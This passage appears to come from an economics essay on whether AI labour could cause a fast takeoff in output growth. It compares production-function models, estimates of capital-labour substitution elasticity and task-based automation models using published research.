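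Erdil and Besiroglu credit the idea partly to the economist Robin Hanson, who published a growth model with machine intelligence in 2001. In their summary of Hanson's model, expensive AI at first does only the jobs where it has the greatest advantage over people, and later does most jobs. Growth then rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computing capacity improves, which Hanson put at about 40%. At 40% growth, output doubles in 2.1 years, which is explosive but not fast enough for a fast takeoff.

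Growth can keep up with the improvement of computers only if cheaper computing keeps raising the output of the whole capital stock. In the min model, cheaper computing stops doing this once computers are a small part of the cost. For the country to grow 40% a year with a saving rate of 60% and 5% depreciation, v + c would have to be about 1.55, which is roughly half the cost of its ordinary machines alone.

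### What an AI worker might cost

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost of an AI worker from the computing power of the human brain. They use the best guess from a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith, 10¹⁵ operations a second, which comes to about 3 × 10²² a year. They assume the work runs on Nvidia's H100 chip, which costs $30,000 plus $30,000 for electricity over three years. At 40% of its maximum speed, the chip delivers about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. Dividing the yearly operations by this figure gives about $15,000 per worker.

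This figure is closer to a yearly running cost than a purchase price, because it spreads the cost of the chip and its electricity over three years of work. At that speed one chip could run about 1.6 such workers, so the chip alone costs about $19,000 per worker. The two numbers are close, so the distinction matters less than the uncertainty about the brain.

They put the estimate into a growth model in which the economy divides its investment between AI workers and ordinary capital. As in Trammell and Korinek's model, labour and capital can partly replace each other, and labour receives 70% of income. Growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than

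s^(10/7) × $150,000

At $15,000 per worker, a saving rate of about 20% is enough, which is within the range Western countries have reached. This calculation ignores depreciation. If AI and other capital lost about 30% of their value each year, the required saving rate would double to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. Delays of a few years in building AI workers would reduce growth only slightly.

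The result is much more sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power. If matching a person takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, which Erdil and Besiroglu treat as a higher-end estimate, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest its entire output to grow 30% a year. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies, and mention that advanced industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000 each. But developers can train one system and copy it many times, and better software may eventually need less computing power than the brain.

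Dividing these costs by $141,000, a worker's output when v is 3, gives c. The growth rates in the table are for the min model, with a saving rate of 60% and 5% depreciation on all capital.

| AI worker | Cost | c | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess for the brain, no robot | $15,000 | 0.1 | 14% |
| Best guess, with a $100,000 robot | $115,000 | 0.8 | 11% |
| Higher-end estimate, no robot | $150,000 | 1.1 | 10% |
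| Higher-end estimate, with a robot | $250,000 | 1.8 | 8% |

These hardware prices date from 2023. Erdil and Besiroglu report that the price of computing halves about every 2.5 years. If that trend continued, the $15,000 worker would cost about $6,500 in 2026, though this is an extrapolation, not a market price. They warn that demand for AI could push up the price of computing. In the min model, the cheaper worker would raise growth only from 14.3% to 14.7%.

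Cheaper robots and much cheaper computing would matter more if AI workers turned out to be expensive. In one illustration, Latham-Proença assumes that the cost of automation, c, halves every three years. It would then fall from 3 to 0.3 in ten years, and the growth rate that the country could sustain would rise from 5% to 13%. Latham-Proença doubts that anyone can measure these costs well, because software, robots and the other capital needed to use them are hard to compare on a single scale.

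Falling costs also affect how fast AI labour can multiply. If the cost of computing power halves every 2.5 years, each dollar spent on hardware buys about 1.3 times as much of it every year. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given performance, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates of how long they take to halve it, 16 months and 9 months. If these gains applied equally to running AI workers, then together with cheaper hardware they would let constant spending buy between 2.2 and 3.3 times as much AI labour each year, a range that includes the tripling threshold. Both estimates are a weak guide to AI workers in general, because the 16-month one comes from computer vision and Erdil and Besiroglu discuss both in connection with the cost of training. Rising spending would increase the multiple. The starting point is also low. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that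 all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US labour force.

AI labour could therefore be cheap in both the min model and Erdil and Besiroglu's model, but the two differ in how much equipment it needs. With a saving rate of 20%, the min model can't grow faster than 6.7% a year, even if AI is free and nothing wears out. Erdil and Besiroglu's model reaches 30% because its AI workers can produce with very little equipment. When labour receives 70% of income, the most productive split of investment is 70% for AI workers and 30% for everything else. At $15,000 per AI worker, that leaves each one with about $6,400 of equipment and buildings, compared with $424,000 for each American worker today. At 30% growth, each dollar of this capital would have to produce about $5 of output a year, compared with 33 cents in the US today.

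## What if capital and labour can partly replace each other?

Erdil and Besiroglu's model and the min model give such different results because the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (σ) is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Most of the evidence suggests values in between, and within that range the gain from unlimited labour can be anything from nothing to a thousandfold rise in output.

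Economists usually cover the whole range with the constant-elasticity function, which appeared in Solow's 1956 paper and became popular after Solow, Kenneth Arrow and two colleagues used it in 1961. It is easiest to read if K, L and Y are multiples of today's levels, so that all three equal 1 today:

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a is the share of today's income that goes to the owners of capital. If a is 0.4, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6% for any elasticity σ above 0. The value of σ determines how fast this gain shrinks as labour increases.

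As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a × L^(1−a), which many growth models use because it is simple. It keeps the income shares of capital and labour constant whatever happens to technology. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) explains that economists moved to the more general function partly because labour's share has fallen in advanced economies since the 1980s.

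### How much unlimited labour adds

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1/(a/K + (1 − a)/L)

With an a of 0.4 and today's capital, ten times as much labour raises output to 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or 2.17 times its old level. With still more labour, the second term shrinks towards zero and output approaches 1/0.4, or 2.5. The same thing happens for every σ below 1. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ disappears as L grows, which leaves

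Y = a^(−σ/(1−σ)) × K

Output is then proportional to capital, as in the min model, but each dollar of capital produces more than it does today. In the country from the earlier sections (a v of 3, a saving rate of 24% and 5% depreciation), a σ of 0.5 would lower v to 3/2.5, or 1.2. Growth after the jump would be 24%/1.2 − 5%, or 15% a year.

| σ | Output with 2 times the labour | With 10 times | With 100 times | With unlimited labour | Later growth with unlimited labour |
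|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3% |
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.5 | 15% |
| 0.75 | 1.49 | 3.2 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 120% |
| 1 | 1.52 | 4.0 | 15.8 | no limit | no limit |

The pure min model therefore gives the smallest gain from unlimited labour. Growth stays at 3% in that model, and any ability to use labour in place of machines raises it.

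A capital share of 40% is also a cautious choice. With the one-third share used in the earlier calculations, the limits for a σ of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would be 1.44, 3 and 27.

When a is 0.4, unlimited labour can double output, and so cause a fast takeoff on its own, only if σ is above about 0.43. When σ is 0.5, doubling output takes six times as much labour as today.

AI labour would also have to grow very quickly. Suppose σ is 0.5, the capital stock stays fixed and AI labour triples every year. That growth was just enough for a fast takeoff when machines were never scarce, but here output never rises by more than 27% in a year, because the gain from each additional worker is already shrinking by the time AI does much of the work. To double output in one year, AI labour would have to grow about 55-fold in that year.

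If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 0.75 and capital is fixed, tripling AI labour raises output by at most about 50% in a year. Growth in capital would raise output further, but output would still double over four years before it could double in a single year, so the takeoff would be slow.

The very large figures at a σ of 0.75 also depend on extreme amounts of labour. Multiplying today's labour by a thousand raises output about tenfold, and multiplying it by about a million brings output close to its limit of 15.6 times today's level. If AI labour costs anything, an economy would stop adding it long before that point.

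### Unlimited machines and a fixed number of people

The same formula gives a much less favourable result if capital becomes unlimited and human labour stays fixed. For σ below 1, output approaches (1 − a)^(−σ/(1−σ)) times its old level. If a is 0.4, this limit is 1.19 times the old level when σ is 0.25, 1.67 times when σ is 0.5 and 4.6 times when σ is 0.75. After that, output can grow only as fast as labour does, so even a country that invested all its output could not keep growing by adding machines.

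For this reason, capital can usually drive growth on its own in growth theory only if σ is above 1. Trammell and Korinek's central question about AI is whether it will make capital a close enough substitute for labour for this to happen. They reserve the term "transformative AI" for AI that does.

For substitution to sustain growth, σ must be above 1, but even that may not be enough. As machines multiply, output per dollar of capital falls towards a^(σ/(σ−1))/v. Even if people and machines were perfect substitutes, a dollar of capital in the example would eventually produce only 13 cents a year, compared with 33 cents today. At a saving rate of 24%, the country would reinvest about 3 cents of that, less than the 5 cents lost to wear, and growth would stop. At a saving rate of 60%, the country could keep growing only if σ were above about 3. For substitution to produce rapid growth, AI would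 also have to make the machines more productive.

One argument requires σ to be above 1, while the other gives growth at every σ, because they define capital differently. In Trammell and Korinek's general case, AI and robots belong to K, and L is the work of a fixed number of people. In the min model with AI labour, AI's work belongs to L, so the labour supply can grow and equipment can accumulate without a shortage of workers.

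Suppose every excavator needs exactly one driver, but a factory can build robot drivers. Investing in both excavators and robots then makes it possible to dig without any people. Total capital, including the robots, has become a perfect substitute for human labour, even though excavators and driving are still perfect complements.

Trammell and Korinek's robot model from the previous section has the same structure, except that σ between equipment and labour is 1. They compare the arrival of humanoid robots to a rise in population through immigration.

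If σ between equipment and labour is below 1, an economy's gains are limited when labour grows faster than equipment. Evidence for a σ below 1 therefore does not rule out growth driven by AI labour.

Substitution may also matter more in some industries than in others. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines can make more machines without people, but consumer goods still need human labour. If σ is 1 in consumer industries and capital's share there is a third, consumption grows a third as fast as capital, so 30% growth in capital gives 10% growth in consumption. If σ is below 1 there, the supply of human labour still limits consumption.

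### Estimates of σ

Researchers usually estimate σ from how firms respond to different prices. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of using machines, and firms respond by using 5% more capital per worker, σ is about 0.5.

The estimates vary widely. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collects 3,186 of them from 121 published studies. Their average is 0.9 when each study counts equally, which seems to support the Cobb-Douglas function. If that average is right, unlimited labour could raise output about 3,800-fold.

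Gechert and colleagues argue that much of the average published estimate of σ comes from publication bias. Researchers tend to discard negative estimates because a negative σ makes little economic sense, but they publish estimates that are too high by the same amount because those look plausible. If this happens, imprecise studies should report higher values on average, and they do. Gechert and colleagues estimate that a positive value is six times as likely to be published as a negative one. Several ways of correcting for the bias bring the average down to about 0.5.

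Two choices of method reduce the average further. In comparisons between countries, other national differences can look like an effect of wages, so the authors prefer comparisons between industries. They also prefer studies that use the price of capital over studies that look only at wages. Together, these choices lower the average to 0.3. A fuller attempt to weight studies by quality also gives 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.6.

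The authors acknowledge that others may define good practice differently, and that many of the studies share the same data. Their estimate goes back up to 0.5 if they accept comparisons between countries. None of their variants makes a σ of 1 plausible.

In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2021) first estimated σ at the level of individual American factories. They compared factories in the same industry but in different local labour markets, assuming that machines cost about the same everywhere while wages differ. Their estimates were between about 0.3 and 0.5. More productive factories could raise local wages, so Oberfield and Raval also used wage differences with other causes, such as a pleasant climate that makes people accept lower pay. This gave similar estimates, from about 0.3 to 0.6.

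A whole industry can substitute more easily than any of its plants. When wages rise, plants that use a lot of machinery can undercut plants that use a lot of labour, and customers switch to them. In the simplest version of Oberfield and Raval's model,

σ for the industry = (1 − χ) × σ for each plant + χ × ε

where ε measures how readily customers switch between products, and χ measures how much plants differ in their use of capital. If all plants use the same mix, χ is 0. If some use only capital and the others only labour, it is 1. In the data it averages about 0.1 within industries. Combining all these effects, Oberfield and Raval put σ for American manufacturing as a whole at 0.5 to 0.7.

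Fixed proportions in every factory don't imply fixed proportions in the economy, which matters for the min model. Oberfield and Raval cite Hendrik Houthakker, who showed in 1955 that an economy made up of only fixed-proportions producers can have a σ of 1 overall. His result requires a particular spread of productivity among the producers. Real plants differ much less, so switching by customers accounts for only about a third of total substitution in manufacturing. If labour became cheap, customers would switch towards products that use a lot of labour.

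Some well-known estimates are higher. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated σ at 1.25 from changes in the price of capital across countries, and Thomas Piketty put it between 1.3 and 1.6. Such estimates require separating firms' responses to prices from changes in technology that favour capital. As Oberfield and Raval note, Peter Diamond and two colleagues proved in 1978 that this can't be done with figures for output, inputs and their returns over time without further assumptions.

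The table shows what the lower estimates imply for the example country, again with an a of 0.4 and a saving rate of 24%.

| Estimate | σ | Output with unlimited labour | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues, preferred | 0.3 | 1.5 | 7% |
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected only for publication bias | 0.5 | 2.5 | 15% |
| Gechert and colleagues, top of the preferred interval | 0.6 | 4.0 | 27% |
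| Oberfield and Raval, single plants | 0.3 to 0.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 7% to 15% |
| Oberfield and Raval, all US manufacturing | 0.5 to 0.7 | 2.5 to 8.5 | 15% to 63% |

On these estimates, unlimited labour would speed up growth, but σ is not known precisely enough to tell whether output could double. The manufacturing figures may also be a poor guide to housing, transport or health care.

### Short-run and long-run substitution

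Firms can't change much of their equipment within a year. Gechert and colleagues find that explicitly short-run estimates of σ are about 0.4 lower than long-run ones. Their preferred short-run value is −0.11, with an interval from −0.38 to 0.15. A negative σ makes no sense here, so the estimate is best read as about zero. Even if σ were 0.15, the top of that interval, unlimited labour would raise output by only about 18%.

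Oberfield and Raval's estimates, by contrast, describe the long run. Wage differences between areas of the US last for decades, so the plants in their data have had time to adopt equipment that suits local wages.

A simple way to combine the two is to assume that existing machines need a fixed number of workers, while new machines can be designed to use any amount of labour. An excavator already on a site needs one driver, but a firm that expects drivers to cost nothing might buy several cheap, simple excavators instead of a large automated one.

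Suppose σ is 0 for existing machines and 0.5 for new ones. Output doesn't jump when unlimited labour arrives. In the first year, the country with $100 billion of output builds $24 billion of new machines. These add $20 billion of output, because their v is only 1.2, while wear on the old machines removes $5 billion. Output therefore grows 15% that year and keeps growing at that rate, doubling in 4.6 years.

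The long-run σ therefore affects growth from the start, but the sudden jump disappears. For a fast takeoff, growth from new machines alone would have to reach 69.3% a year. At a saving rate of 24%, this requires a long-run σ above about 0.71, slightly above the top of Oberfield and Raval's range. At a saving rate of 60%, a σ of about 0.59 is enough. That is near the top of Gechert and colleagues' interval and in the middle of Oberfield and Raval's range.

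Existing equipment is probably not quite so rigid. AI labour could run machines at night, and better maintenance could keep them working for more of the day. These changes would bring back part of the jump.

### AI as a separate kind of capital

None of these estimates includes AI as a separate input. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, August 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, adds AI to a model that already distinguishes buildings, equipment, and workers with and without college degrees. The model combines equipment first with college-educated workers, then with AI, and then with workers without degrees, using a separate elasticity of substitution at each step.

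They chose the elasticities that best fit American data on wages, income shares, output and returns to capital. They used spending on computers and related equipment as a proxy for AI because data on AI chips cover only a few years.

They estimate an elasticity of 0.89 between AI and the combination of skilled workers and equipment, which makes the two slight complements. The elasticity is only 0.24 between skilled workers and equipment, and about 2.7 between the skilled bundle and less skilled workers. The 0.24 is the closest of the three to the σ in the min model, and is towards the low end of the other estimates. The 0.89 instead measures how easily computing hardware can replace skilled people and their equipment together.

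In their model, halving the price of AI raises AI capital by 89% in the long run but output by only about 1%. Output rises so little because AI has a weight of just 2.4% in the skilled bundle. Their estimates imply that even unlimited AI, with all other inputs fixed, would raise total output less than 20% above its level at the data's reference point.

This limit depends on the assumption that AI is separate from labour. In the model, more AI helps a fixed number of skilled people but never adds to them. The model may describe the computers of the past few decades well, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if AI did those people's jobs.

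### When labour is a hundred times more abundant

All the estimates of σ come from economies with roughly today's proportions of labour and capital. The elasticity could differ at another mix of inputs, but using a constant-elasticity function means assuming that it doesn't. Oberfield and Raval don't make this assumption. Their aggregate σ describes the response to a small change in prices, and they don't derive a production function for the whole economy from it.

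Small errors in the assumption that σ is constant lead to large errors in estimated output when labour multiplies. Suppose σ is 0.5 until labour has doubled, when output is 1.43 times its original level. If σ stays at 0.5, unlimited labour raises output to 2.5 times the original level. If σ drops to 0, output never rises above 1.43 times that level, and if σ rises to 0.75, the limit is 7.7 times. We could not distinguish these three cases using data from economies with up to twice today's labour per machine.

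The price changes would also be far larger than any in the data. With a σ of 0.5, a hundredfold rise in labour per unit of capital would reduce the ratio of wages to the cost of using machines to a ten-thousandth of its present level. Oberfield and Raval's estimates come from much smaller wage differences between American towns and cities.

Estimates of σ may be too high or too low for an economy with plentiful labour. Once an excavator runs around the clock and has all the maintenance it can use, more labour adds nothing, so σ should fall at some point. Solow's compromise, in which proportions are flexible within a range and fixed beyond it, also implies this. On the other hand, σ could be higher if equipment were designed for nearly free labour, which nobody has yet had a reason to do. Oberfield and Raval calculate that if new technology responds to prices, σ for manufacturing lies between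 their main estimate and 1.

Poor countries have much more labour per machine than rich ones, so they offer a partial check, but the evidence conflicts. In a 2014 version of their paper, Oberfield and Raval reported that σ for manufacturing is substantially higher in less developed countries. Gechert and colleagues cite a study by John Duffy and Chris Papageorgiou that suggests the opposite, but find no systematic difference in their own collection of estimates.

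## What if AI can do only some of the work?

AI may be able to do some kinds of work long before it can do others. People then have to do the rest, and the supply of human labour can limit output even if AI labour is free.

Suppose the building firm has 20 employees, each working full time on a different task, such as driving, surveying or wiring, and it can't finish a building without all 20 tasks. If AI takes over ten tasks and the people who did them learn the other ten, each remaining task has two people and the firm can put up twice as many buildings. If AI takes over 19 tasks and everyone learns the last one, the firm can put up 20 times as many. But if nobody can learn a new task, output doesn't rise, because each remaining task still has only one person.

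Economists call this a task model. In its simplest form, a list of tasks replaces L in the min model, and the task that gets the least work limits output:

Y = min(K/v, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Here x₁ is the yearly output that the work done on the first task can support, and so on. Let f be the share of human work that AI takes over at negligible cost, measured by the time people used to spend on it. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, L people do what (1 − f)L people did before, so

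output = L/(1 − f)

as long as capital keeps pace. Output reaches 2 times its old level when AI does 50% of the work and 20 times when it does 95%. The last few tasks matter most. Going from 90% to 95% doubles output, just as going from nothing to 50% does.

### Output when automation advances steadily

Suppose f rises steadily from 0 to 1 over T years and human labour doesn't grow. When τ years are left, people still do τ/T of the work, so output is T/τ times its old level. A year later it is T/(τ − 1) times. Output doubles over the year if

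T/(τ − 1) = 2T/τ, which gives τ = 2

The first one-year doubling therefore starts two years before AI can do everything, whether the whole process takes five years or fifty. If T is under two years, the doubling is under way within a year of the start. The table shows a ten-year process.

| Years left | Work done by AI | Output | Growth over the coming year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 1.0 | 11% |
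| 5 | 50% | 2.0 | 25% |
| 3 | 70% | 3.3 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 5.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 90% | 10.0 | no limit |

When the one-year doubling starts, output is T/2 times its old level. If T is at least six years, output has tripled over the previous four years, from T/6 to T/2. If T is between four and six years, automation began less than four years earlier, and output has at least doubled since then. If T is under four years, output has not yet doubled, so the takeoff is fast. With ordinary growth of 3% a year as well, the takeoff is fast only if T is under about 3.7 years.

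*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates two paths on which the automated share of tasks rises steadily to 100%, one over five years and the other over 20. In 2023 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave the same range, five to 20 years, for when AI would be able to do everything people can. Both paths take longer than four years, so by this rule both would lead to slow takeoffs.

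Output doubles each time the share of work that still needs people halves. If AI took over, say, 3% of the remaining work every year, output would grow at a steady 3% and never take off. In Korinek and Suh's model, whether growth takes off depends on how complex the hardest human tasks are. If their complexity has an upper limit, perhaps because the brain has limited computing power, AI can do every task by a definite date. If there is instead a long tail of ever more complex tasks, AI takes over a constant proportion of the remaining work each year, and output grows at about the pace of the past century.

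The country from the earlier sections cannot build machines fast enough to keep up with the ten-year path, because even at a saving rate of 60% its capital grows only 15% a year. Automation raises the labour limit at a rate of 1/τ, where τ is the number of years left until AI can do every task. This rate passes 15% when 6.7 years are left and AI does a third of the work. From then on, capital limits output. When AI takes over the last task, output is about 4.1 times its old level and has never doubled in less than 4.6 years.

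### When workers can't change jobs

Suppose only a share m of workers can move to any task that needs them, and the rest can do only the task they have. The people available for the remaining work are those who always did it, plus the displaced workers who can move, so output is

1 + m × f/(1 − f)

times its old level. The last column of the table repeats the earlier calculation for each value of m, again with enough capital and steady automation.

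| Workers who can move | Output when AI does 50% of the work | When AI does 95% | Takeoff is fast if automation takes less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.0 | 20 | 4 years |
| Half | 1.5 | 10.5 | 5.3 years |
| A quarter | 1.25 | 5.8 | 13 years |
| A tenth | 1.1 | 2.9 | 39 years |
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | any length of time |

If workers cannot move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, output stays flat until AI takes over the last task. Human labour then no longer limits output, which jumps to whatever the capital stock allows. With plenty of spare machines, the takeoff would be fast even if automation had taken a century, but firms would have had little reason to build spare machines.

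Davidson's model of takeoff speeds also divides work into tasks. When AI takes over a task, the model immediately moves the workers to tasks AI can't do, so nobody is unemployed until AI can do everything. Davidson has acknowledged that this is unrealistic. He thinks the assumption is reasonable for a coding assistant that takes over part of a job, but wrong for AI that replaces a whole occupation, such as truck driving. He thinks delays in moving workers would slow the takeoff, though less in AI research than in the rest of the economy, because he doesn't expect AI to replace whole research jobs one at a time.

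Davidson is right that delays reduce growth in the early stages. The four-year test can still give the opposite result, because it compares the final rise with the growth before it. If workers are slow to move, output grows less before AI takes over the last tasks, and then rises more steeply.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) allows for limited mobility by giving each skill its own set of tasks. As AI takes over tasks in a set, people with that skill crowd into the remaining tasks. Once AI takes over the last task, their pay drops to the cost of the computing power that could replace them. If computing power is the scarce input, firms automate gradually and people have time to move, but if software holds AI back, each breakthrough displaces people immediately, and wages rise and fall in jumps.

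### When further automation adds nothing

Unlike Y = min(K/v, L), most task models count an excavator as capital that has taken over digging from people with shovels. Capital can fully replace labour within a task that machines can do, but the two remain complements overall because the economy needs every task.

In Korinek and Suh's version, a unit of capital does as much of an automated task as a unit of labour. If machines can do a share φ of all tasks, including those they took over long ago, each of these gets K/φ of capital and each human task gets L/(1 − φ) of labour. With no substitution between tasks, output is

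Y = min(K/φ, L/(1 − φ))

Automation concentrates people on fewer tasks and spreads capital over more of them. This raises output only while labour is the scarcer input. The two limits meet at

φ = K/(K + L)

and output is then K + L. Automating another task beyond this point adds nothing, because the machines for it have to come from other tasks that need them just as much. Korinek and Suh show that the threshold is the same for any elasticity of substitution above 0.

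If there is as much capital as labour, output stops rising once machines can do half of all tasks, at twice what people could produce without machines. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, output stops rising once machines can do 91% of tasks, at 11 times what people could produce without them. In a simulation with the same ratio and an elasticity of 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%.

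An economy can therefore become capital-limited while people still do some of the work, and further growth has to come from building more machines. The change can also reverse. In another of Korinek and Suh's simulations, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Labour stops being scarce and wages collapse, but labour becomes scarce again once enough capital has accumulated.

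### The weak-links argument

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the task model to AI in 2019. They assumed that machines take over tasks at a given pace and that neither people nor machines get better at any one task. They emphasised that the tasks AI can't do may hold back growth, but found that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since tried to measure how much these "weak links" matter. They use American data on output, capital, labour and income shares, covering private business from 1950 to 2023 and agriculture from 1950 to 2021. They also study computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017. The March 2026 version is preliminary, and they warn that the numbers may change.

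They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Substitution between tasks should be harder than the estimates in the previous section suggest, because those estimates measure substitution between capital and labour, which also includes firms switching a task from people to machines. As further evidence for a value below 1, they note that the share of American business income going to owners of computing equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. When inputs are complements, a large increase in the supply of one lowers its price proportionally more than it raises its use, so its share of income falls.

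The data don't show which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in different years. By this measure, people's share of the tasks in private business fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, or by about 1.7% a year. In the min model, output per person would have grown at the same rate. With an elasticity of 0.3, automation would have contributed 1.7%/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year, to growth.

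This is slightly more than the 2.3% annual growth in labour productivity over the period, adjusted for labour's changing share of income. The difference, about −0.1% a year, is the combined contribution of people getting better at their tasks and every other source of improvement. Jones and Tonetti conclude that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

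Switching a task from a worker to a machine adds nothing at first, because firms switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. If machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened. (Productivity growth here means output growth that more capital and labour don't explain.) People would still have been doing those tasks slowly, and faster machines elsewhere could not have made up for it.

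These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation was really half as fast as estimated, the minimum gap between the improvement of machines and that of people in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The choice of elasticity matters less. With an elasticity of 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 would still have removed at least 57% of productivity growth.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much GDP would rise if AI became infinitely good at all cognitive work, which they assume earns half of labour income, or a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, the rise is a little under a fifth. This result is often used as the simplest statement of the weak-links argument, but it holds everything else fixed, so the displaced workers add nothing to the tasks that remain. If they all moved into the remaining human work and doubled the labour available for it, the same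 formula would give a rise of 48%. If the country also doubled its other capital, output would reach 2.4 times its old level. The original effect is small in large part because the calculation leaves half the workforce idle.

### Two simulated futures

Workers do move in Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future. The economy also spends part of its output on research, which improves machines and lets them take over more tasks. One simulation continues past trends in private business. In the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved much faster and automation went further.

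| | Past trends continue | Everything behaves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | above 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

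In the first simulation, the results are almost the same for 75 years whether or not machines can eventually do every task. After that, growth explodes if they can. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

Even the second simulation probably describes a slow takeoff, because growth rises over decades and output would double over four years well before it doubled within a single year. This is partly because machines at first take over only about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year in one simulation and about 4% in the other. For output to double in a year in the min model, people's share of the work has to halve in that year. In the simulations, automation at its historical pace, or at the pace of the computer industry, leads to a slow acceleration. We can't tell from them whether AI will keep to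 either pace.

The choice of elasticity affects the distant future more than the next few decades. In slides for a January talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and Tonetti used a value of 0.5. With that value, if past trends continue, output is 19% above trend in 2060 and growth eventually explodes, even if some human work always remains. With the later value of 0.3, growth in the same case very slowly approaches a steady 19% a year.

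Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that little in the model is specific to AI. New ideas in it improve all tasks at once, whereas companies would have strong reasons to focus on the tasks that limit output. When people do only 5% of the work, almost all wages go to that 5%, so the reward for automating it is large. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment, because slow-growing human labour is the main limit on growth in the model. People may work with AI on many of the remaining tasks, in which case better AI would raise output there too. Coey concedes that these extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. All of them would make growth faster, but none helps with tasks that AI can't do or assist with.

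### Runaway growth with complementary tasks

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, June 2026) offers one reason why automation might keep advancing. In the model, machines learn from data, and every task produces data, whether people or machines do it. More data makes machines better at the tasks they already do and allows them to take over others, so the data workers produce helps machines replace them.

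With a fixed capital stock, the share of tasks done by people falls slowly, as a power of time. If it fell in proportion to 1/time, for instance, it would halve between years 10 and 20, then take until year 40 to halve again. In the min model, growth would slow year by year, even though machines would eventually do nearly everything.

But Farboodi and colleagues prove that once capital can accumulate, output can become infinite in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements, additional data is worth less and less, and machines wear out quickly. More output produces more data, which raises output per dollar of capital, so capital grows faster and produces still more output. An elasticity of substitution below 1 slows this process but can't stop it, because the set of tasks that need people keeps shrinking.

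The proof does not establish when output would become infinite. Suppose the growth rate starts at 3% a year and is proportional to output raised to the power ω. If we ignore depreciation, output becomes infinite after 1/(ω × 3%) years, which is 67 years if ω is 0.5 and 333 years if it is 0.1. Jones and Tonetti applied a similar formula to their January figures and got 178 years.

The result also requires that v falls without limit as data accumulates and that machines can learn every task. If a few essential tasks always need people, output eventually reaches the same limit as in Jones and Tonetti's simulation. So whether such tasks exist matters more for long-run growth than the elasticity does.

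### Which tasks can hold back growth

Under the min function, the economy needs more of every task to grow. Restrepo instead divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for output to keep growing, and it becomes extremely valuable if it doesn't. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, delivering goods and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy grows, without its price rising excessively. It may include crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges.

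Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do any work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. The economy then automates all bottleneck work, because otherwise the fixed number of people doing it would limit output as everything else grew. Some supplementary work may be left to people permanently, but this doesn't slow growth. Output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power.

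Restrepo assumes that AI can do physical work by controlling machines, and that enough computing can even make up for the lack of a human therapist's empathy. Even if this is wrong, a task that only humans can ever do limits growth only if it is bottleneck work, so a list of jobs that AI will never do isn't enough to show that growth must stay slow.

### One task in 20

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a senior researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), accepts that some bottlenecks may remain but argues that they would matter little for a long time. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before the economy needed more workers, because workers from the other 19 could move to that task. Binder expects that somebody will probably have worked out how to automate it by then.

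The figure of 20 is 1/(1 − 0.95), and it is conservative in a model with some substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti put the gain from perfectly automating 95% of tasks at 20^(σ/(1−σ)) if no workers move to the remaining tasks. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, that is about 3.6-fold. If all the workers in automated tasks move, output rises another 20-fold, to about 72 times that of an economy in which people do everything.

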